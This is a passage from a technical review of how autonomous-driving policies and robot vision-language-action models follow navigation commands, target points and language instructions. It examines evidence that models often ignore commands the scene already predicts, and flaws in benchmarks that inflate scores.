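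*DriveVLA-W0* (Li, Shang and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on how steady such plans are. It compares three ways of producing driving plans with a vision-language-action model that also learns to predict camera images. All three receive information about the previous action. The first outputs positions directly and trains with absolute error, the second is autoregressive, and the third uses flow matching, which turns random noise into a plan step by step. In three illustrated scenes, the flow-matching plans were unstable, jumping between neighbouring frames in at least two, while the autoregressive plans were steadier. The jumps may occur because flow matching starts from new noise for each plan, but Li and colleagues did not test that explanation or link the jumps to ambiguous commands.

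Their larger comparison fits the argument about averaging. On NAVSIM, with about 103,000 training frames, direct output scored 88.4 out of 100, flow matching 87.2 and autoregression 85.3. After training on 70 million frames of their own data, the order reversed, and the autoregressive version's collision rate was 35% lower than that of direct output. Li and colleagues attribute this to the larger dataset's more varied behaviour, which a model with a single direct output struggles to represent. However, the test after this larger training run covered only 100 difficult scenarios, and the three versions differ in other ways besides whether they average.

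The same work contains a real example of the Y-junction problem. In one NAVSIM scene, the model receives the command "go straight" where the road splits, and it plans a path into the area between the branches. Li and colleagues blame the benchmark's command set, which has only left, straight and right and so cannot specify either branch.

The plan resembles the conditional mean, but averaging may not be the cause. Li and colleagues do not specify which version of the model produced it, and only the direct-output version is trained to minimise a distance between positions. An autoregressive version might drive into the fork because it learned to keep the same heading when told to go "straight", which is correct at most junctions but not where no road continues straight on. In either case, the command does not indicate which branch to take.

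### Ambiguity about where to turn

A command can make the direction clear but leave the place ambiguous. Suppose two roads leave to the left, 15 m and 45 m ahead, and a passenger says "next left". The passenger could mean the first road, or the second if the car seems too close to the first to turn. If half the drivers in the training data labelled "left" took the first road and half drove on to the second, a policy trained with squared loss will steer about half as much as it needs to at the first road. The car then leaves its lane without entering the side road. A policy that sampled a whole manoeuvre would at least turn fully into one of the roads.

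A convention about timing can remove this ambiguity. If drivers press the "left" button only after passing every left turn they don't intend to take, the command always refers to the next left. But commands given to the trained car must follow the same convention. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated car that receives "turn right" earlier than it would have in training and starts to turn. At the junction the command changes to "straight", although the car's heading and the road now favour completing the turn. The policy has never encountered this combination, and the paper warns that a blend of the two manoeuvres could be dangerous. It presents the case as an illustration and does not report how often it happens.

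Adding a distance to the command, as MP3 does, also helps. With position errors of about 5 m, a distance can distinguish turnings 30 m apart, but not 8 m apart.

### Target points and their shortcut

A target point is more precise than a discrete command. At the Y-junction, a point on the left-hand branch identifies which branch to take.

Jaeger and colleagues trained two versions of TransFuser, one with discrete commands and one with target points. The points lay in the centre of the lane, about 30 m apart on average. In two simulated towns that neither version had seen in training, the version with discrete commands completed 56% of its routes on average and strayed from them 0.86 times per kilometre, while the version with target points completed 84% and never strayed. The version with target points also had a higher driving score, which multiplies route completion by a penalty for infractions,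 but the difference (39 versus 32) was smaller than the variation between training runs.

Besides clarifying the driver's intention, the target points helped the car return to the centre of its lane. When the researchers forced cars out of their lanes, the planned waypoints led towards the nearest target point, even though the training data contained no such situation. The expert's path always passed through the target points, so the policy had learned to steer towards them. This re-centred the car at each one and corrected accumulated steering errors. Discrete commands contain no information about position, so the 28-point difference in route completion cannot be attributed to clearer intentions alone.

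Steering straight at the next target point is a shortcut, a simple rule that works on the training data but fails elsewhere. If a car is 20 m before a right-angled left turn and its target point is 20 m beyond the corner, a straight line to the point leads 45 degrees to the left, across the inside of the bend. Jaeger and colleagues found such errors in two models, TransFuser and TCP, which both planned paths into the opposite lane at night. TransFuser also predicted a map of the scene as a side task, and this map was quite accurate, so the network contained information about the road that its driving plan did not use.

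They traced the problem partly to a step that averaged the network's information over the whole scene, which discarded much of the information about where things were. Replacing this step with an attention mechanism, which can use information from particular places, raised route completion from 84% to 93% and reduced collisions with static objects from 1.04 to 0.55 per kilometre. Adding training images from shifted and rotated camera positions, similar in purpose to Codevilla and colleagues' steering noise, reduced these collisions further, to 0.10 per kilometre.

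Target points can also be ambiguous. A point in the next lane specifies where the car should end up but not when to change lanes. The expert in such simulations follows a dense route that contains this information, while the policy receives only the point. In *LEAD*, Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) found two common failures in a later version of TransFuser. When the target point was far away or in an odd position, such as behind the car in a roundabout, the plan broke into disconnected pieces. When the point was in the next lane or inside an obstacle, the car steered aggressively towards it and ignored obstacles and other traffic.

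Part of the cause was where the point entered the network. A small module at the end received it, after the rest of the network had processed the scene, so the point strongly influenced steering but was barely combined with the information about traffic. The predicted speed did not depend on the point. Nguyen and colleagues removed that module and fed the point in earlier, alongside the scene information. The driving score rose from 34.1 to 40.7 on Longest6 v2, a benchmark of routes about 2 km long, and from 84.9 to 87.3 on Bench2Drive, which has 220 short routes built around particular traffic situations.

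They then gave the policy three points (the previous, the current and the next) and switched to each new point sooner. When the current point is only two or three metres away, it contains almost no information about the path, so the next one becomes important. The scores rose again, to 42.1 on Longest6 v2 and 89.3 on Bench2Drive. The Longest6 v2 gain is smaller than the variation between training runs, but the Bench2Drive gain is more convincing.

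As the policy relied less on single points, it deviated from the route more often. Steering toward the point had caused the car to ignore obstacles, but it had also brought the car back to the route after errors.

### Different points in training and testing

A policy that receives target points also depends on how the planner spaces them. Each point is fixed on the route, so the distance to the current target shrinks as the car approaches and jumps when the next point becomes the target. Both the distances and the jumps are larger when the points are sparse.

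Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found that the planner used for Bench2Drive's tests spaced its points differently from the one that collected the training data. In training, the median distance to the target point was 4.94 m, and 90% of distances were between 4.06 and 6.60 m. In the tests, the median was 16.64 m for the model VAD and 64.60 m for UniAD, whose target point was behind the car in 13.7% of frames. The simulator reads the discrete command from the same place on the route as the target point, so this mismatch also affects the timing of command switches.

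There is a second problem in the controller that converts a model's planned positions into steering. The controller also computes the angle towards the target point, and uses it instead of the model's angle whenever the target-point angle is smaller or the car is far off its intended heading. In some scenarios this happened in more than half of all frames. This substitution can hide a model's steering errors or cancel a swerve around an obstacle.

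The researchers corrected both problems, one after the other, and tested the models on ten routes.

| Test conditions | UniAD, driving score | UniAD, success | VAD, driving score | VAD, success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 53.4 | 30% | 52.4 | 30% |
| Controller always uses the model's steering | 19.8 | 0% | 52.5 | 30% |
| Target-point spacing also corrected | 26.1 | 10% | 59.3 | 30% |

A simple comparison program that ignored all sensors, drove at 5 m/s and steered toward the target point scored 48.6, close to both models under the original conditions. Much of UniAD's apparent ability to follow a route therefore came from the controller. Correcting the spacing improved both models' driving scores, although with ten routes, one success changes the success rate by ten percentage points. The correction was incomplete. VAD's median distance fell to 6.09 m, but in 12.7% of frames its target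 point was now behind the car because the car had left the intended path.

### Navigation paths and turn-by-turn instructions

Several points in a row form a navigation path, which shows the shape of the route as well as its next position. Shen and Li (2024), in *Utilizing Navigation Paths to Generate Target Points for Enhanced End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, obtained such paths from Google Maps for the nuScenes recordings. Their system receives the next 50 m of the path as points 5 m apart. Because the map's positions can be wrong by metres, it uses the direction from each point to the next and discards the exact locations. For consecutive points pᵢ and pᵢ₊₁, the input is

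dᵢ = pᵢ₊₁ − pᵢ, together with cos hᵢ and sin hᵢ

where hᵢ is the direction of dᵢ. The system then considers many possible target points, mostly along the lanes it has detected, and gives each a probability. It picks the most probable one and plans a path to it. This commits the plan to one branch before the system works out the details.

Shen and Li compared a navigation path, a discrete command and no navigation input on scenes that UniAD's labelling rule would call "left" or "right", which can include lane changes and bends. The planned positions were on average 1.40 m from the driver's with the path, 1.86 m with the command and 1.52 m with no input. The collision rates were 0.47%, 1.28% and 0.78%, respectively. The discrete command was therefore worse than no command in these scenes. These were open-loop tests, so a car acting on the plans might have done better or worse.

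In a separate comparison on the full validation set, removing the step that selects a target point and producing the plan directly from the path raised the average error only slightly, from 0.61 to 0.63 m, but raised the collision rate from 0.20% to 0.71%. Two plans can be about equally close to the recorded one on average even if one of them passes through another vehicle.

Turn-by-turn instructions add words to the path. In *Unveiling the Surprising Efficacy of Navigation Understanding in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, each instruction gives the current action, its distance and time, and the next action. The eight possible actions include "keep left" and "keep right", which would distinguish the two branches of the Y-junction. If the next action is still ambiguous, the instruction adds a detail such as entering a left-turn lane. The researchers tested these instructions with paths of different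 densities, all covering the next 40 m, and added noise to the paths to imitate positioning errors. The table gives NAVSIM scores, which combine safety, progress and comfort.

| Navigation path | Without turn-by-turn text | With turn-by-turn text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.9 | 86.4 |
| 2 points, 20 m apart | 86.4 | 87.6 |
| 4 points, 10 m apart | 87.7 | 88.2 |
| 8 points, 5 m apart | 87.2 | 87.6 |

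A discrete command alone scored 86.1, hardly more than no navigation input. Adding the text improved the score at every path density, and a path of four points worked better than one of eight. The paper attributes this difference to a dense path constraining the policy too much when it has to go around an obstacle. If so, a precise signal can hurt performance by fixing details that a coarse command leaves to the policy.

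The differences are small, however, and the paper does not report how much results vary between training runs. The researchers also calculated the time in each instruction from the recorded drive, so the text may help partly because it reveals the driver's future speed, which a real navigation app would have to estimate.

### Rough sketches

If there is no planner, a person can draw the route. In *CANVAS*, Choi, Cho and colleagues (2024) trained a robot to follow a line sketched on a map and a sentence such as "You must drive on the sidewalk". At each step, the policy receives the camera image, the sentence and the map, which shows the sketch and the robot's path so far. It outputs four waypoints, each chosen from 128 possible movements.

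The researchers used a fixed set of movements so that the policy could represent several good routes without averaging them. For example, a sketched line that runs straight through a pillar is compatible with passing it on either side, but the average of those two routes would lead into the pillar. A set of 128 movements worked better than sets of 32, 64 or 256. The researchers did not report a version that predicted positions directly, so how much the fixed set reduces this averaging is unknown.

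For the training data, people drew sketches and then steered simulated robots along sensible routes, for 48 hours in total. Some of the sketches were precise, while others deliberately passed through walls or objects. The researchers trained a large model with about 8 billion parameters and a small one with 0.7 billion. The large model's success rates were:

| Environment | Precise sketch | Misleading sketch |
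|---|---|---|
| Simulated office, seen in training | 100% | 100% |
| Simulated pavement, seen in training | 87% | 53% |
| Simulated orchard, seen in training | 67% | 60% |
| Simulated gallery, not seen in training | 100% | 33% |
| Real office | 93% | 33% |

The large model succeeded with every misleading sketch in the simulated office but failed with two out of three in the gallery. It may have learned the usual routes through familiar places more than a general way to interpret a bad sketch. However, it also failed with about two out of three in the real office, even though a simulated office was based on it. The small model did better with misleading sketches in the real office, succeeding 60% of the time, but worse with precise ones, at 77%. The gallery and the real office each had only ten test routes, half with misleading sketches, and the researchers ran each set three times, so the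 exact percentages are uncertain. A conventional rule-based navigation system succeeded every time with precise sketches in both places.

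## When the agent ignores the command

A policy may also ignore an unambiguous command. The scene often reveals what the expert did, so a policy trained by behaviour cloning can predict the expert's actions almost perfectly without using the command. It will then appear to follow commands until someone asks for something the scene does not suggest.

### How little a command can add

Information theory limits how much a command can improve prediction. Let H stand for entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. For a policy that outputs probabilities, the lowest average loss it can reach from the observation alone is H(a | o), the uncertainty about the expert's action that remains after seeing the scene. With the command as well, it can reach H(a | o, c). The difference is the conditional mutual information:

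I(a; c | o) = H(a | o) − H(a | o, c) = H(c | o) − H(c | o, a)

The last term is the uncertainty about the command that remains after seeing both the scene and the action. It can't be negative, so

I(a; c | o) ≤ H(c | o)

A command therefore can't improve the prediction by more than the uncertainty about the command given the scene. If the scene always reveals which command the expert was following, the command adds nothing.

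Two papers on robot policies, *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) and *APT* (2026), show that if H(c | o) is at most a small number ε, the best policy that ignores the command has a loss at most ε higher than the best policy that uses it. *APT* also argues that training tends towards the policy that ignores the command because that policy is simpler. The bound is a mathematical result, but the claim about training is only plausible, since a policy that reached the exact minimum loss would still use any information the command adds. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) give the same bound in *LangForce* and found that robot arms can ignore sentences in this way.

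An invented example shows the size of the effect. Suppose every junction offers three directions, and the driver took the one that the scene suggests in 95% of the recordings and each of the others in 2.5%. Then

H(c | o) = −0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 2 × 0.025 log₂ 0.025 ≈ 0.34 bits

If the scene gave no clue, the figure would be log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If only one training example in ten comes from a junction, and the command doesn't help elsewhere, the command can lower the average loss by at most 0.034 bits.

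Suppose a tester requests each of the three directions in turn at every junction. The table compares three policies. The second policy always obeys a command that matches the scene, but obeys other commands only half the time.

| Policy | Agrees with the recordings | Obeys when each direction is requested |
|---|---|---|
| Uses only the scene | 95% | 33% |
| Obeys half of the unexpected commands | 97.5% | 67% |
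| Always obeys | 100% | 100% |

The recordings separate the first policy from the last by only 5 percentage points, while the requests separate them by 67.

Balancing the training examples by command doesn't necessarily help, because the car may already be turning left in most of the examples labelled "left". A branched model uses the command to select a module, but most current driving models aren't branched.

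### Recordings that give the turn away

Gao and colleagues found this redundancy in NAVSIM. In 78% of the turns in its training data, the car had already begun to rotate or slow down, so the turn was evident from its past motion. In about half of the test turns, the car starts mid-turn, and nearly every plan continues the turn, even when the model receives no route.

WA-JEPA is a driving model that also predicts how the scene will develop. When researchers changed its command to "straight" in 300 test scenes where the driver had turned, it still planned the turn in 279. It did so even where the car's past motion gave no sign of the turn, so the images must have been enough for it to predict the turn. At T-junctions in a simulator, changing the command from "left" to "right" moved the end of its plan by less than one degree. The same change turned the plans of two other models, UniAD and AutoVLA,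 by about 80 degrees.

The command did reach WA-JEPA's planner. Changing it from left to right altered the planner's internal values about as much as changing the speed reading by 1 m/s, even after the last layer. But the speed change rotated the three-second plan by 2.5 degrees, while the command change rotated it by less than one degree, no more than redrawing the random noise from which the model generates its plans. The final step, which converts internal values to positions, had apparently learned to use the speed but not the command. In a simulator that labels the exits at each junction, WA-JEPA reached the correct exit at 86% of junctions with only one possible exit, but at 65% of those with more than one.

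DrivoR, which generates 64 candidate plans and picks one with a learned scorer, uses its command only at low speed. In scenes recorded just before a turn, a "straight" command usually made it abandon the turn if the car was moving slower than 3 m/s. At 5 m/s or faster, most of its plans followed the driver's turn even when the command was the opposite. Human drivers have usually slowed down by the time they turn, so DrivoR's training examples of commanded turns come mainly from slow cars.

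When DrivoR drove by itself, its median speed was 8.6 m/s at the junctions where it missed its turn. Gao and colleagues repeated 110 of these missed turns with a false speed reading of 2 m/s. DrivoR then turned in 63 of them and completed 33. When they instead raised the reading by the same amount, it completed only one. The model had learned to respond to the command, but only when the speed reading was low, and it often drove too fast for that.

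### Requesting the other directions

In *NaviHydra*, Wu, Steiner and colleagues (2025) developed measures of obedience for planners that choose from a fixed set of paths. One such planner, Hydra-MDP, learns to predict how a simulator would score each path for safety, progress and comfort, and picks the one with the best combined score. These scores don't penalise taking the wrong road, so if the expert turned left, a plan that goes straight on or turns right can score just as well.

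Their first measure, navigation compliance, is 1 if the last point of a plan lies on a lane that belongs to the route, and 0 otherwise. Parallel lanes that lead to the same goal also count, so the measure cannot detect a missed lane change. A slow plan that ends before the junction also scores 1 if its lane leads to the goal.

The NaviHydra paper also used navigation compliance as a training target for its planner and tested three versions. On the ordinary NAVSIM test, where each scene has its recorded command, the version with no command input complied in 89.6% of scenes. Adding the command raised compliance to 97.8%, and adding the compliance target raised it only to 98.0%. The ordinary test is therefore a weak measure of obedience, because the planner usually complies even without seeing the command.

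For a harder test, Wu and colleagues selected 1,884 moments from scenarios with junctions and gave the planner each of the three commands in turn at each one. Their controllability measure gives a plan its usual driving score if its shape matches the command and zero otherwise. The printed formula is a sum, but the published values appear to be averages on a scale of 100. A planner that ignores its commands produces the same plan all three times. That plan can match only one command, so the planner can earn at most a third of its driving score. The last column of the table adds this limit.

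| Planner | Compliance, ordinary test | Driving score, imposed commands | Controllability | One third of driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSR | 90.7% | 32.7 | 22.6 | 10.9 |
| TransFuser | 96.9% | 71.7 | 22.8 | 23.9 |
| Hydra-MDP | 97.7% | 88.0 | 28.3 | 29.3 |
| NaviHydra | 98.0% | 91.4 | 36.2 | 30.5 |

TransFuser and Hydra-MDP score no higher than the limit for planners that ignore every command. They may still respond to some commands, because the limit assumes that every plan matches one of the commands, and some plans match none. The NaviHydra version without a command input scored 22.5, well below its own limit of 29.3. SSR clearly responds to its commands, but it often leaves the road when it does.

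The compliance target, which had made almost no difference in the ordinary test, raised NaviHydra's controllability from 31.3 to 36.2. The driving score also rose, from 89.1 to 91.4 under imposed commands and from 92.1 to 92.7 in the ordinary test.

This test is flawed because it gives all three commands even where the road has only two exits. In one scene where going straight was impossible, SSR followed the command anyway. NaviHydra turned left and stayed on the road, which was sensible but earned no credit for controllability.

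Wu and colleagues later revised the paper under the title *Closing the Navigation Compliance Gap in End-to-end Autonomous Driving* and built a dataset, NavControl, that avoids the problem. It contains 14,918 junction scenes from NAVSIM, each with every feasible command. The test set has 1,512 scenes and 3,531 commands, and Hydra-MDP complied with 69.6% of those commands.

This figure combines recorded and alternative commands, so it overstates how often Hydra-MDP followed the alternatives. If each scene has one recorded direction, there are 1,512 recorded commands and 2,019 alternatives. A model that ignored the command and always took the recorded direction would score 43%. If Hydra-MDP followed recorded commands as often as in the ordinary test, it followed just under half of the alternatives. But the ordinary test includes many easy stretches of road, so at junctions Hydra-MDP probably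 followed recorded commands less often, and alternatives somewhat more often than this estimate.

Without the compliance target, Wu and colleagues' own planner complied with 64.8% of the directions in NavControl, compared with 97.8% in the ordinary test. Some of the difference may come from the sensors, because the version in the ordinary test used cameras and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances), while the version tested on NavControl used only cameras.

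NavControl's scenes can also serve as training data. If a scene appears with three commands equally often, H(c | o) rises to 1.58 bits, and a policy that ignores the command can no longer reach a low loss. Ordinary behaviour cloning can't use such examples, because nobody recorded an expert taking the other exits. But a simulator can score every path against any route on the map, so a planner that scores fixed paths can still train on these examples.

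### A stricter test of alternative routes

*PlanContext* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) changed the command in recorded NAVSIM scenes and tested 23 published driving models. In 334 cases, the car could reach the requested alternative route within two seconds. The models succeeded in 10.0% of these cases on average, and the best model, OneVL, succeeded in 22.5%.

To succeed, a plan had to be acceptable under both the recorded and the alternative command, and its path had to change towards the new route. The whole car had to stay within the permitted part of the road at all eight planned positions, and the plan had to pass NAVSIM's safety checks. A model that turned the correct way but cut a corner therefore failed, so the 10% is not comparable with Hydra-MDP's 69.6%.

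The recorded scene can also make an alternative command hard to carry out, because the car's speed and position suit the manoeuvre the driver chose. Success fell from 15.6% when the decision was least urgent to 3.2% when it was most urgent. Some failures may therefore have occurred because the turn was difficult from the recorded position, even for a model that used the command.

*PlanContext* also reports that models with higher driving scores tended to respond less well to changed commands, with a rank correlation of −0.54. This result depends on the driving score used. On the full NAVSIM test, ChainFlow-VLA had the highest score and was also the third best at following alternative routes, at 21.0%.

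The negative correlation between driving scores and command following uses scores recalculated on the selected scenes with the recorded command. On these scenes, the eight models that almost never followed an alternative route scored within one point of their full-test results, while the other 15 lost between 7 and 12 points. Harder scenes alone should have lowered every model's score, so the command, or the way the test supplied it, may have hurt only the models that respond to commands. *PlanContext* does not explain the split, so its correlation is weak evidence that driving well conflicts with following commands.

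### Failed turns in closed loop

All of these tests score single plans. To test whether models can complete a turn, Gao and colleagues built LaWanle, a set of 269 turns in three simulators reconstructed from real driving: 57 in AlpaSim, 113 in Odyssey and 99 in HUGSIM. In each original recording, a human driver made the turn, which was about 90 degrees.

Scoring begins 20 m before the junction and ends 5 m after it. A model fails if it leaves the road, causes a collision, doesn't take the turn, stalls or never reaches the junction. Running a red light doesn't count as a failure, and a collision caused by another vehicle removes the turn from the results. The table gives the share of scored turns that each model passed and, in brackets, the share it did not take.

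| Model | AlpaSim | Odyssey | HUGSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 4% (2%) | 9% (3%) | 57% (0%) |
| AutoVLA | 19% (9%) | 13% (2%) | 42% (7%) |
| DrivoR | 13% (21%) | 38% (14%) | 54% (22%) |
| WA-JEPA | 9% (42%) | 33% (11%) | 68% (20%) |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 66% (6%) | 28% (16%) | 42% (6%) |
| garage | 54% (0%) | 41% (0%) | 51% (3%) |

The models' average pass rate is 36%, although four of them produced successful plans for 86–95% of turns in NAVSIM under a stricter rule. A replay of the human drives passed 88–100% of the turns.

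Averaged over the table, models did not take the turn in about 10% of cases, roughly a sixth of the failures. This probably understates disobedience, since a wrong turn can also keep a car from reaching later junctions. In Odyssey, the six models never reached 161 of their scored turns, and in 103 of these cases the simulator had ended the drive because the car left the route at a junction. Still, most failures in the table involve executing the turn badly. In HUGSIM, leaving the road accounts for nearly half of them, and in almost all of these cases the car hit something beside the road.

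Gao and colleagues tested models on each HUGSIM turn from eight slightly different starts. On 23–41% of the turns, most models passed from some starts and failed from others, and AutoVLA did so on 69%. The command was the same each time, so a model that passed from one start and left the road from another was not simply ignoring it. The passing and failing paths usually separated inside the junction, where the failing car's heading drifted and the model corrected it too little.

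Two interventions support this explanation. In the first, rotating the car by 4 degrees towards a model's vulnerable side as it entered the junction caused three models to fail between 18% and 32% of the turns they had otherwise passed. Moving the car sideways by 5 cm had almost no effect. In the second, the researchers rotated each plan by the car's heading error relative to the human path. In AlpaSim, this rescued 7 of 10 failed turns for garage and 9 of 19 for a model that Gao and colleagues had trained themselves. It also rescued 20 of 42 failed Odyssey turns across three models. Rotations by the same angles in random directions rescued 0, 2 and 1 turns respectively.

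The earlier test with DrivoR and UniAD suggested that late commands explain few failures, and inaccurate routes do not seem to explain many more. Placing garage's target points exactly on the human path fixed 6 of 12 failed turns, but irrelevant changes made for comparison fixed 4 of 12. A sample of 12 is too small to rule out a modest effect.

The effect of the route can be measured by comparing garage with a version its developers published from the preceding stage of training, before the model had received any target points. On NAVSIM, their driving scores differed by less than half a point. In closed loop, the version without a route passed fewer turns in every simulator.

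| Simulator | With route | Without route |
|---|---|---|
| AlpaSim | 54.2% | 46.9% |
| Odyssey | 40.6% | 21.5% |
| HUGSIM | 51.3% | 22.7% |

In HUGSIM, the share of missed turns rose from 3% with a route to 39% without one. The version with a route also had an extra training stage, so the comparison is imperfect, but the increase suggests that most of the loss in performance came from not knowing which way to go.

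A plan that misses a turn can score almost as well on NAVSIM as one that makes it. In one scene, the human driver turned right by 50 degrees. The version of garage that was given a route planned a right turn and scored 0.98, while the version that had no route planned to go almost straight and scored 0.95. NAVSIM scores only the next four seconds, and at the start of a turn a car going straight can stay on the road for that long.

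### Measuring obedience

A test of obedience should include a policy that receives no command. If that policy scores almost as well as one that receives commands, as garage did on NAVSIM without its route, the test can't show whether a model obeys. Testers should also report results for recorded and alternative commands separately, because a model may match the recorded commands by responding only to the scene.

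Tests also need commands that the agent should delay or refuse. *PlanContext* includes commands for turns that are still too far away, turns that do not exist, and turns whose decision point the car has already passed. A model that ignores every command can do well in these cases. DynVLA Stage 2 never succeeded in following an available alternative route, but scored 64.5% on average across these three situations. StateMLP, whose name suggests that it plans from the car's own motion without camera images, succeeded on 15.6% of available alternative routes, more than the average model, but scored only 8.7% when it should have waited or refused. The benchmark combines the two scores with a geometric mean, the square root of their product, so a model that never follows an alternative route scores zero overall.

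An average pass rate also depends on the mix of commands. Xie and colleagues tested driving on 210 simulated routes and calculated the share of instructions that a model passed for each type of command, then weighted each type by how often it occurred to get an overall figure. They describe their manoeuvres as balanced, but with the same weighting, a model could get a high average on a test made up mostly of "go straight" commands while missing every turn.

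Closed-loop tests should record separately whether the car began the requested manoeuvre and whether it completed it. In AlpaSim, UniAD and WA-JEPA both passed fewer than 10% of their turns. UniAD usually left the road or never reached the junction, and it failed to take the turn in only 2% of cases, compared with 42% for WA-JEPA. More practice at steering through bends might help UniAD, but WA-JEPA would also need training examples in which the command changes the correct action.

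## Policies that take instructions in ordinary language

A driving model with four commands can carry out only requests that its designers anticipated. A vision-language-action model (VLA) accepts any sentence, but this helps only if the sentence changes what the robot does. Researchers have tested this mostly on robot arms, where they can change the instruction without moving the objects on the table.

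### From a sentence to a movement

A typical VLA has two parts. The backbone, a vision-language model already trained on images paired with text, converts the camera images and the instruction into lists of numbers. A second network, the action expert, converts those numbers into movements. In π0.5, an open-source VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, the backbone has about 3 billion parameters and the action expert 300 million, according to *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026). The action expert gets its information about the scene and the instruction only through the backbone, so it can't correct the mistake if the backbone confuses two cups.

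Models connect the two parts differently. In π0.5, the action expert can draw on the backbone at every layer. In NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7, only one in four of the action expert's 32 layers takes in information about the words.

Developers train these policies by behaviour cloning, with a sentence as the command. A person steers a robot arm through a task while a computer records the images and movements, and each recording is labelled with a sentence such as "put the corn in the pot". Developers usually train the model on a large general collection first (DROID, for example, has 76,000 demonstrations) and then fine-tune it on a smaller set for their own robot and tasks. The policy outputs an action chunk, a short series of movements.

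Models also differ in how they produce the chunk. OpenVLA treats movements as tokens, like words in a text. Its successor, OpenVLA-OFT, outputs numbers and is trained with absolute error, so when two movements are equally common, it can still output a movement in between. π0.5 and GR00T use flow matching, which largely avoids this problem.

Let x₁ be the recorded action chunk and x₀ a chunk of random noise of the same size. For a time t between 0 and 1, the training program mixes the two:

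xₜ = (1 − t) x₀ + t x₁

The action expert v receives the mixture xₜ, the time t and the backbone's output o, and training adjusts its parameters θ to

minimise over θ: E ‖ v(xₜ, t, o; θ) − (x₁ − x₀) ‖²

The difference x₁ − x₀ points straight from the noise to the expert's movement, so the network learns which way to change a partly random movement to make it more like the expert's. To act, the policy draws fresh noise and follows the predicted direction in small steps until t reaches 1.

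This is a squared error, the same kind of error that made the driving policy at the Y-junction steer at the divider. It does less harm here because the policy can gradually tell from the mixture which movement to complete. Suppose the arm can reach for a bowl on the left (+1) or on the right (−1), and the demonstrations are evenly split. At t = 0 the mixture is pure noise, so the best prediction points towards the average, 0. Suppose that at t = 0.8 the mixture is 0.7. The noise must then have been −0.5 if the expert went left, or 7.5 if the expert went right. Since the noise has a standard deviation of 1, −0.5 is an ordinary value and 7.5 practically never occurs, so the expert almost certainly went left. The best prediction is therefore 1 − (−0.5) = 1.5, and following it for the remaining 0.2 of the time adds 0.3, which brings the movement to +1.

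The finished movement therefore reaches one of the bowls, but the random noise determines which one. An instruction that names the left bowl should point the prediction towards +1 from the first step.

### What pretraining should add

Robot datasets contain few sentences, and those are repetitive. If the instruction in every demonstration uses the word "apple", nothing in the data would teach a network trained only on them to respond sensibly to "fruit". A backbone trained on images and text should already connect the word "fruit" with images of apples. This would help with coarse commands, because people often name a category when any member of it will do.

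Fine-tuning can damage this knowledge. In *Mantis*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two VLAs, π0.5 and their own Mantis, on a real robot in three scenarios. They tested each scenario with four instructions from training and four new ones, some of which required recognising Taylor Swift or doing simple arithmetic. π0.5 carried out almost none of the new instructions, and Mantis did better on both the old and the new ones. Mantis's robot training also included language tasks, which should help it retain what the backbone had learned. On MME, a test of questions about images, Mantis scored 2,070, its original backbone scored 2,217, and an earlier VLA called ECoT scored zero.

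The robot comparison doesn't isolate the effect of language training, because Mantis also has a different backbone and learned to predict future camera images. Answering questions about a picture is also a different skill from following an instruction to move an arm. A model might identify the apple as a fruit when asked and still reach for the object it grasped in training.

### Taking the words away

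Training a policy without instructions can show whether a task requires them. Lian and colleagues did this on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four suites of ten tasks each. In three suites, each scene has only one task. In the fourth, LIBERO-Goal, the same objects are used for several tasks, such as putting a bowl in a drawer or on a stove.

| LIBERO suite | Trained with sentences | Trained on images only |
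|---|---|---|
| Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

A high score on LIBERO-Object is therefore no evidence that a robot follows instructions. On LIBERO-Goal, the policy given no sentences did about as well as picking one of the ten tasks at random.

Lian and colleagues also trained on two large collections of real robot recordings, where the loss was 0.13 without sentences and 0.08 with them. They call these losses comparable, but the first is more than 50% higher, so the sentences did help somewhat. The version without sentences succeeded in almost none of its trials in a simulator that looked different from the recordings.

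In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) changed the instructions given to models already trained with sentences. The study covers five VLAs and more than 420,000 rollouts (complete attempts at a task). The table gives success rates with the correct instruction and with an empty one.

| Model | Object, correct | Object, empty | Goal, correct | Goal, empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
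| π0.5 | 91.0% | 31.6% | 92.6% | 5.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100% | 96.0% | 98.0% | 12.0% |
| X-VLA | 100% | 60.0% | 94.0% | 10.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 93.0% | 70.0% | 97.0% | 0% |

All four models' success rates fell far more on LIBERO-Goal than on LIBERO-Object. Grant and colleagues conclude that language matters when the scene does not determine the goal. The individual percentages are less certain than they look, because each π0.5 figure comes from 500 attempts that cover only ten starting arrangements, one per task, and each OpenVLA-OFT figure with an empty instruction comes from only 50 attempts.

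An empty instruction is also an odd test, because the models never trained on one. π0.5 lost about 59 points on LIBERO-Object, a suite that Lian and colleagues' model could solve without any words, so the unfamiliar input may have disrupted it. The fifth model, SmolVLA, is a clearer case. With an empty instruction, its success rate on LIBERO-Object fell from 89.2% to zero in 500 attempts. A different version of SmolVLA, trained on the MetaWorld benchmark, succeeded in 82% of attempts on easy tasks with an empty instruction, compared with 85% with the correct one. Both versions have the same architecture, so the difference must have come from their training.

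Naming the wrong object is a better test, because the input still looks like an ordinary instruction. On LIBERO-Object, X-VLA completed the original task in 60–90% of attempts when the instruction named another object, and GR00T did so in 50%. On LIBERO-Goal, X-VLA's rate was 4–10% and GR00T's was zero. The low rates show that the wrong word disrupted the original behaviour, but they do not show that the robot followed the new instruction.

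Grant and colleagues also put "do not" in front of the instruction. π0.5 completed the forbidden task in 29 of 30 attempts, compared with 26 of 30 for the normal instruction in the same experiment, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The words "do not" apparently had no effect, although the rest of the instruction may have. Robot demonstrations show people doing things, so they offer little opportunity to learn what a prohibition means.

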